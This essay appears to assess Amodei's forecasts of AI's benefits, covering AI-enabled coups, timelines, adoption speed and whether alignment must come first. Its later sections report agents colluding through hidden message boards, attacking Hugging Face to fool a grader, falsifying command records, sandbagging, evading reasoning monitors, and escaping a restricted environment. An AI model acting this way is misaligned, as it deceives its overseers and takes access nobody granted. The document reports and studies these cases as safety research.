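Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects most likely to try. One danger is a secret loyalty, where developers train an AI to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If the military and several ministries used copies of that AI, the loyalty could compromise all of them at once. Forethought recommends checking systems for secret loyalties, buying AI for critical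 work from several suppliers, and giving more than one group access to the best models.

Coups of this kind have never happened, so the argument depends on how capable and obedient AI becomes. The entente strategy could increase the danger, because it would give a few governments and companies very powerful AI, much of it secret. Amodei partly agrees. He ranks democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the possible threats, and also lists AI companies such as his own. He wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and suggests that courts or a legal panel could have the power to switch such weapons off.

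Citizens could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI met those needs, leaders would have less reason to listen to citizens, even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) asks how people could still influence institutions that no longer run on human labour.

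Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Some political scientists have found that oil wealth makes democracy less likely, though others dispute this. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive such a change.

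### Technology and political choice

Better technology could do much to provide reliable advice on benefits and cheap, fair mediation, and a government that wants these services will probably be able to buy them within a few years. But making courts fairer requires agreement on what fairness means, and the entente strategy requires allies who trust one another and rivals who accept the offer. More intelligence can inform those decisions but can't make people agree to them.

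The harmful uses need much less agreement than the beneficial ones. A ruler can order surveillance or autonomous weapons without asking anyone, but has to accept limits on their own power before citizens' assemblies and independent courts can work. This is a good reason to believe Amodei's claim that AI will not favour democracy by default. Timing also matters, because voters, soldiers and officials can demand legal limits most effectively while governments still need their cooperation.

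## Are the assumed timelines realistic?

The optimistic forecasts depend on when powerful AI arrives and how long people then wait for the cures, growth and better government. The benefits would come seven years later if powerful AI arrived in 2034 instead of 2027, and 25 years later if the wait after its arrival lasted 30 years instead of five.

A forecaster can predict AI's technical progress well and still misjudge its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a forecast of the next five years of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, found his predictions about the technology remarkably accurate. Kokotajlo has conceded that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

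### Has powerful AI arrived?

By December 2026, AI had some of the properties in Amodei's definition and lacked parts of others.

| Property | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | No result in biology compares with those in mathematics |
| Can use everything a remote worker can use | Mostly met | People still approve access and place orders in laboratory work |
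| Works alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks when unsure | Partly met | Days are possible in some fields, but agents sometimes do things nobody asked for |
| Operates robots and laboratory equipment | Partly met | People still do much of the physical work |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed met for some tasks | Companies don't publish how many copies of their best models they can run |
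| Copies can work separately or together | Met | Developers can't always control how the copies cooperate |

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge chose the general approach, and says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community confirmed that it is correct.

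Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. A week earlier, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that in October the mathematician Terence Tao did not expect a solution before 2050.

Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concludes from the proof that a lack of raw intelligence was never what held AI back in other fields, which need specialist knowledge, context and know-how. He may be right, but then the proof is less useful for predicting when those fields will follow. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that mathematics works by deduction alone,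 while physics and other sciences need experiments to choose between theories. In biology, AI has designed proteins that bind to their targets and noticed an unusual enzyme system, but it has not taken a major discovery from first idea to proven tool.

AI also works alone for much longer than it did a year ago. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 4 hours and 49 minutes. It could complete 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Claude's protein design sessions lasted one or two days, for work that takes a specialist weeks or months. If a session replaces three weeks of a specialist's time, Claude works about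 10 to 20 times as fast as the specialist.

Amodei's definition also requires AI to behave like a good employee, and the record on that requirement is worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The incident shows that copies of an AI can cooperate on a large scale, and that they may act without asking first.

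Control of laboratory equipment has advanced the least. Even in the Chalmers yeast experiments, which used robots, people did some of the physical work. This gap matters more than most for Amodei's medical forecast, because an AI that has to wait for a person to move samples can work only as fast as that person does.

### How close is AI to doing AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic uses AI to build AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes most of it to AI. Human researchers remain in charge. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR also concluded that AI can't yet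 make the most important contributions to training a model on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the rise in overall progress. They may have overestimated the gain, as programmers in earlier studies did. Another possible explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes that part 12 times faster and the whole 1.7 times faster, the part originally took about 45% of the total time. Even if AI reduced that time to zero, the whole would be only about 1.8 times faster.

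METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which suggests that the share is growing or that the staff's estimates are too high. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check.

### What forecasters expected, and what they expect now

Amodei's dates have slipped slightly. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2025 he expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. A year later he thought it could be two years away. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, which fits his record so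 far.

The best-known rival forecast is "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its detailed story, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon far exceeds human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the co-authors, describes this as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed, although many people took the title as the group's best guess. It says that Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028 and that other members of the team expected a later date.

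The group soon moved its dates later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, partly because AI seemed to be speeding up research less than expected. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that the new forecast put automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

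The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027".

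That average hid a large miss on AI's boost to research. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that in an earlier grading by the group, this boost was only 17% of what the story had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Revenue later overtook the prediction.

Forecasts changed again after the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which puts it five months ahead of "AI 2027". In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, the milestone closest to Amodei's powerful AI, will arrive before 2028.

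A simple calculation from the August update shows why the dates move so much. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold gain. He assumed that the gain minus one doubles every five months:

Months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the gain is instead six times, half of what Anthropic's staff reported in November, the same formula gives fewer than ten months, or about September 2027. Using this one survey answer, even halved, moves the date eight months earlier.

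Other experts are unconvinced that AI research will take off by itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, thinks the dispute may matter little in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman in most respects soon anyway.

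On present evidence, powerful AI is likely to arrive between 2027 and the early 2030s, and the recent surprises favour the earlier part of that range. But the group moved its dates by several years in each direction within 20 months, so it can't know them precisely. The earliest dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Amodei says Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

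### The moving start of the 5 to 10 years

Amodei's promise about medicine has changed since 2024, mainly in when the countdown begins.

| Statement | Promise | Start of the countdown | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | When powerful AI arrives | 2031 to 2036 at the earliest |
| Essay, September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years" | September 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
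| Video for investors, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade | November 2026 | Before late 2036 |
| Speech at Anthropic's stock market listing, November 2026 | A century of scientific and medical progress could fit into a decade | When AI is sufficiently powerful | None |

The first three rows give almost the same dates, but only because the 2024 essay used the earliest possible arrival. The September essay drops the condition, so it keeps the original schedule only if powerful AI has more or less arrived. Amodei may believe it nearly has, since he writes there that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If it arrives at the end of 2027, his original forecast gives 2032 to 2037, and part of that range falls outside the decade he promised investors.

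The investor video also promises more than the 2024 essay did. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes the passage from the video and calls it the most compelling case for Anthropic's approach that he has seen. But EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares it with the essay, which was more careful about each disease. The essay said some rare cancers might persist, proposed preventing Alzheimer's because existing damage could be hard to undo, and described better treatments for heart disease. The video promised the same outcome for all of these diseases while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

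Amodei was more cautious at the listing on November 19. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes him as saying that "sufficiently powerful AI", working with people, could compress a century into a decade, restoring the condition in his original claim. Open Magazine reports that he also said experiments and clinical trials would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially. So by his own account, the compressed 21st century has not yet shown up in finished treatments.

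The investor version is the hardest to defend. At the median pace of 2025, a drug that entered its first trial on the day of the video would win approval in late 2036. Approval also doesn't eliminate a disease. Pills that cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients in about three months have been available since the mid-2010s. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had the disease in 2022, and that it killed roughly 240,000 that year. Many did not know they were infected, and others could not get the drugs.

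### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most benefits of AI will take decades to arrive, even if AI itself keeps improving quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect very large effects.

They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with a language model, a code editor built on it, and people who use the editor to make simple apps. A breakthrough speeds up invention but may do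 little to speed up diffusion.

People who doubt that AI's benefits will arrive quickly most often compare it to electricity, and the history of electricity supports them. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't reach about half until around 1920. At first, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

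Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and regulators to keep moving slowly because of failures like this, and think the slow pace is right.

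Ordinary work can also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust user counts. In September 2025, they added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose models that reason at length before answering on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them.

### Do the 2026 figures support them?

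Some of the newest figures are the kind they distrust. Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives* reports that, according to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, most Fortune 500 companies use Claude. That figure doesn't distinguish a company where ten employees use Claude from one where ten thousand do.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers usually pay more when they use AI more. Business Today reports that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and describes a 1,200% surge. Few technologies have grown so fast at that size. Still, the total equals only about 0.14% of US GDP for those months, and some of the money came from abroad.

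The share of working hours in which people use AI is the most direct measure of its diffusion. By November 2025, it had reached almost 6% in America. If the true figure in August 2024 was 2%, near the middle of the earlier range, the share tripled in 15 months. If it keeps tripling at that rate, people will use AI for half of all working hours by spring 2028. If it instead keeps gaining about three percentage points a year, it will reach half in 2039. Both projections fit the two measurements, so the hours data can't yet show whether diffusion will be fast or slow.

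Even if people used AI for half of all hours, that would not show whether the timelines are realistic, since they could be using it to write emails. HotNews reports that Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said in early 2026 that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change.

### Could AI do the work of adoption?

The best reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI agents, unlike electric motors, might be able to redesign a factory themselves. An agent could connect itself to a hospital's record system, rewrite old software, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. Consultants, programmers and lawyers do this work now, and Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to replace such white-collar workers before 2028. A firm might not even need to reorganise, because it could give an AI the job of a remote employee, with the same email account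 and manager.

Patel titled part of his interview with Amodei "Is diffusion cope?", meaning that talk of slow adoption might be a comforting excuse. The gains that Anthropic's staff report have grown a great deal within months, which gives that view some support. But Anthropic is close to the easiest case for adoption, because it is a software company that builds the AI, employs experts in using it and needs no regulator's permission.

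Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI can't remove the most persistent limits, because they lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone knows the delay is costly, because modernising it requires many organisations to agree and change together. In legal disputes, both sides can use AI to produce more documents, so the extra work may cancel out instead of making justice cheaper.

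Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their theory is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and METR's findings make that possibility look closer. But they see limits there too for now. In *At a glance*, they list an August 2026 essay that concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

The reply is convincing where adoption is slow because skilled labour is scarce, for example when a company has to replace old software. It is much weaker where adoption is slow because it requires evidence, money or consent. Medicine, the field in which Amodei is most confident, depends heavily on all three.

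Yet "decades" may be too pessimistic for medicine, because hospitals don't have to reorganise to use a new pill as factories did to use electricity. By the end of 2022, two years after regulators first authorised the COVID-19 vaccines, about two thirds of the world's people had received at least one dose. Governments had paid for most of those doses and set up places to give them. Many governments did neither on a comparable scale for hepatitis C, and tens of millions of people still hadn't received the existing cure.

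## Must alignment come before the benefits?

People who say alignment must come first may mean that developers should secure it before training a more capable model, before releasing one, or in step with rising capability. A company can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The strictest standard is to wait for evidence of alignment before training a model. Developers can't test a model before training it, so they have to judge from smaller models whether their methods will work on a larger one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied this standard to its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for achieving results. OpenAI put the run on hold in August while it collected more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

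Developers who delay a model's release can examine the finished model first. In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to Zvi's *AI #188*. But a model can do harm before release, because developers let it run code and use tools during training and testing.

Under the approach Amodei calls pacing, companies can keep training and releasing models as long as alignment keeps up with capability. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

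### The argument from irreversible harm

The case for putting alignment first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The largest promised gains need AI systems that act on their own and in great numbers.
2. Such systems could do great harm if they were misaligned.
3. People could not undo some of that harm.
4. Developers must therefore secure alignment before anyone relies on such systems.

The first premise fits Amodei's millions of virtual biologists and the growth forecasts in which AI replaces most workers. It doesn't fit every promised gain, since AlphaFold helps drug designers without acting on its own.

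Numbers alone make the second premise plausible. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one of every million tasks. A user who gave it ten tasks a day would wait about 270 years, on average, for an incident. A million copies each doing ten tasks a day would cause an average of ten incidents a day. The copies also have the same training, which means many may fail in the same situation at the same time.

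As for the third premise, engineers usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines can ground similar aircraft. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug. But if an AI copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, or helped someone release a dangerous virus, nobody could simply recall the AI or the virus.

Even so, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company might safely use an AI it didn't fully trust if it limited what the AI could reach, watched what it did and could switch it off. OpenAI relies on monitoring and security as well as alignment. It estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is expensive, but a company could afford it.

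Securing alignment first cannot mean proving that a large model is aligned, because nobody knows how to do that. Whether looking inside models would help is a separate question. A more defensible conclusion is that developers need stronger evidence of alignment as they give AI more power. They need less evidence for an AI that suggests experiments for a biologist to check than for one that orders DNA and runs the laboratory.

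### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence for the second premise comes from an incident in July 2026, which Amodei describes as an attack by a swarm of agents. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents assigned those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

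METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. They believed the grader would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

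Few people were affected, but the agents' reasoning is worrying. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that many copies of an AI will keep one another honest.

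Hundreds of these agents did something other than report failure when given impossible tasks. This matters for research, which is full of such tasks. An AI scientist told to find a drug for a target that no molecule can reach would be in much the same position, and people would need it to report that it had failed.

The incident also shows why checks before release come too late for some risks. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

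Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the incident she helped investigate was a major warning shot and might be the last.

The evidence supports them only in part. The agents wanted better scores, and METR reports no plan among them to gain lasting power or hurt anyone. METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it noted every omission important to its conclusions. The incident shows that misaligned agents can cooperate on a large scale, but how much harm they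 would be willing to do is still unknown.

### Can people rely on an AI scientist's results?

Misalignment could spoil the benefits of AI without causing a disaster. Some agents in the July incident learned to falsify the record of their work, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found falsified commands in about 7% of the records it examined. The falsified commands were small tests of the technique, meant to deceive the automatic grader, not people.

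An AI scientist could do the same to laboratory records if its developers had rewarded it for successful experiments. Suppose 5% of its results were false, and a proposed treatment depended on 20 results. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were true would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. If 1% were false, the chance would be about 82%.

Alignment matters less when people can easily check the AI's work. Mathematicians could accept the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because a computer had checked every step. A clinical trial would expose a useless drug, but only after patients had taken it and the company had worked on it for years. Biologists could repeat the AI's experiments before the trial, but that would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

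METR ran into this problem during its own investigation. It had over a thousand very long records to read in six days, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Their search for falsified commands missed some by the agent that had started the main message board.

An AI might also deliberately do worse work than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably fail to notice if its model GPT-6 Astra did this covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra already sandbags on safety tasks it doesn't like. If he is right, developers who use AI to speed up alignment research may get less help with it than with other work.

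### What developers' own tests show

OpenAI's recent models have not become steadily better aligned. OpenAI's report *GPT-5.6* says that the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they attack anything outside the permitted targets. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI withdrew the model that followed, GPT-6.1 Astra.

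Finding no failures in a test is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. If a model passes all 100 cases, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 600 of 20,000 agents would fail, which is close to the number that attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's results are also mixed. In the company's automated tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than two other earlier models. It went along with harmful requests a little more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim that it had finished a task. During internal use, it occasionally worked around safety systems, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

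A better-aligned model can be more dangerous. Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned release so far and probably its greatest alignment risk, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's safety report. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as large.

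Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that in one evaluation GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always reasoned about how it was being tested, and criticises OpenAI for comparing Sol and Astra on this point in only three evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra could get past the monitors that read its written reasoning, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. So although Astra breaks fewer restrictions than Sol, OpenAI would find it harder to notice if that changed.

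### Stop, slow down or learn by doing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers should stop building transformative AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*.

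Soares set out his reasons in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He says training gives an AI whatever tendencies help it solve hard problems, which can include cheating and collecting resources, rather than teaching it to follow instructions. A much more capable AI, he argues, could wipe people out by competing with them for resources, even if it didn't hate them. He thinks today's models are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once a model could succeed, nobody would get a second chance after a mistake.

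MIRI has drafted a treaty to prevent this, beginning with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* says the treaty would ban any training that uses more than 10^24 calculations. By 2025, about 30 models had used over ten times that amount. Any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility (16 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025). The treaty would still permit narrow AI for uses like medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. It is meant to buy time for research on how to design superhuman AI safely, so it puts alignment first in the strictest sense.

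Yudkowsky regards any outcome short of an effective treaty as a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) is slightly less absolute, describing a halt as the only governance scenario MIRI had studied that didn't carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. But a halt would also be dangerous, because the draft treaty would let countries attack facilities that were developing superintelligence as a last resort, which could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

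Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

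In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

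His comparison with bacteria suggests an objection to his plan, which is that today's models may be just as poor a guide to AI far beyond human ability. Pacing avoids this problem if each model is close enough to the last for the lessons to carry over, which is a good reason for his speed limits. Pacing would work much less well if a small increase in ability suddenly let an AI hide its aims or escape its developer's control.

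Others expect alignment to improve mainly through use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company once imagined human-level AI arriving in a sudden leap, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so releasing models gradually "aids rather than opposes safety".

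OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from staff trials of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly.

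OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught behaviour like this. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can seem harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

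This kind of learning works when failures are small and somebody notices them in time. OpenAI published its account on July 20, a week after its agents had last attacked Hugging Face. At the time, its monitoring focused on everyday internal use and the most important training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. METR cites a presentation in which OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. That problem had therefore been growing for two months while the company learned from other failures.

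Some people think the danger is overstated. Chilson (2026) argues in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. He has a point, since nobody has seen the kind of AI they describe, and their near-certainty rests on a long chain of reasoning. Exame reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity.

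According to Zvi, Huang treats alignment as an engineering problem and expects companies to solve it, but becomes very strict about safety when asked what should happen if they can't. He is used to selling chips, which have to work every time. His confidence is therefore a weaker argument against safety work than it seems. He too wants safe products, and differs from Soares mainly in how hard he thinks the problem is.

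Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger reason for doubting a catastrophe is that they expect organisations to give an AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Hospitals and airlines usually treat new technology this way, and the practice should catch many failures. It offers less protection against agents like those in July, which took access that nobody had given them.

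The philosopher William MacAskill takes a middle position. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his view that the risk of AI taking over is high but perhaps between 1% and 40%, and that many technical and political measures would each help a little. Someone can want strong evidence of alignment first without sharing Soares's estimate. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, though how long they should wait for a safer one depends on what they would lose by waiting.

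### Could narrower AI deliver the benefits?

If developers could get the benefits without general agents, the first premise would fail and much of the dispute would no longer matter. The best example is AlphaFold, which greatly outperforms people at predicting protein structures but can't decide to do anything else. Researchers choose what to do with its predictions.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) considers AI most dangerous when it is highly capable, general and autonomous at once. He would ban that combination until developers could guarantee its safety. He would allow "tool AI", which has at most two of these properties to a high degree, and build an industry on it. For example, an auction-bidding program can be autonomous because it does little besides bid. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else.

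In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He sees no need for "a million digital geniuses" when millions of human experts could use better tools. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that people could still build more powerful AI later, whereas they might not get another chance after a disaster.

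Aguirre acknowledges that a narrower tool can still cause harm. A program that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin, even if it had no aims of its own. Narrow AI therefore reduces the alignment problem more than it reduces misuse.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, wants to build general AI without agency. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions on any subject but have no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design and give a mathematical argument for its safety.

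Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The predictor would learn from human writing without taking every claim as a fact. If a company claims on its website that a drug is safe, the training data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Training would reward the predictor for explaining the data, not for what happened after people acted on its answers, so it would have no reason to flatter users or steer them.

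A safety check would compare the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. The system would withhold the answer if

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

Here p is the predicted chance of harm if it answers, q is the chance if it does not, and α is a limit that people set. If answering raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side would be about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). A limit of 0.5 would block the answer and a limit of 1 would allow it.

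The safety argument is that serious deception requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating the danger in 20 separate answers, and had a 10% chance of doing so in each. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 0.1^20, or one in a hundred billion billion. If a single cause produced all the errors, the chance could be as high as 10%. The argument therefore depends heavily on there being no such cause. Bengio and colleagues believe their training method does not encourage coordinated deception, and they also require that nobody has manipulated the training data.

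The proof shows that the approach is promising, but not that anyone can build it. Bengio and colleagues say what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give a finished method for it. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match, the Scientist AI may arrive too late to replace them.

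LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes that a predictive AI could guard other AI systems without replacing them, by judging whether their planned actions might cause harm and blocking those that might. LawZero also expects it to suggest hypotheses in medicine and climate research. But someone could turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The proof doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero is still studying how to make them safe.

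The promised gains differ in how much they need such agents. The table gives a rough division.

| Promised gain | What narrow or non-agentic AI could do | What seems to need general agents |
|---|---|---|
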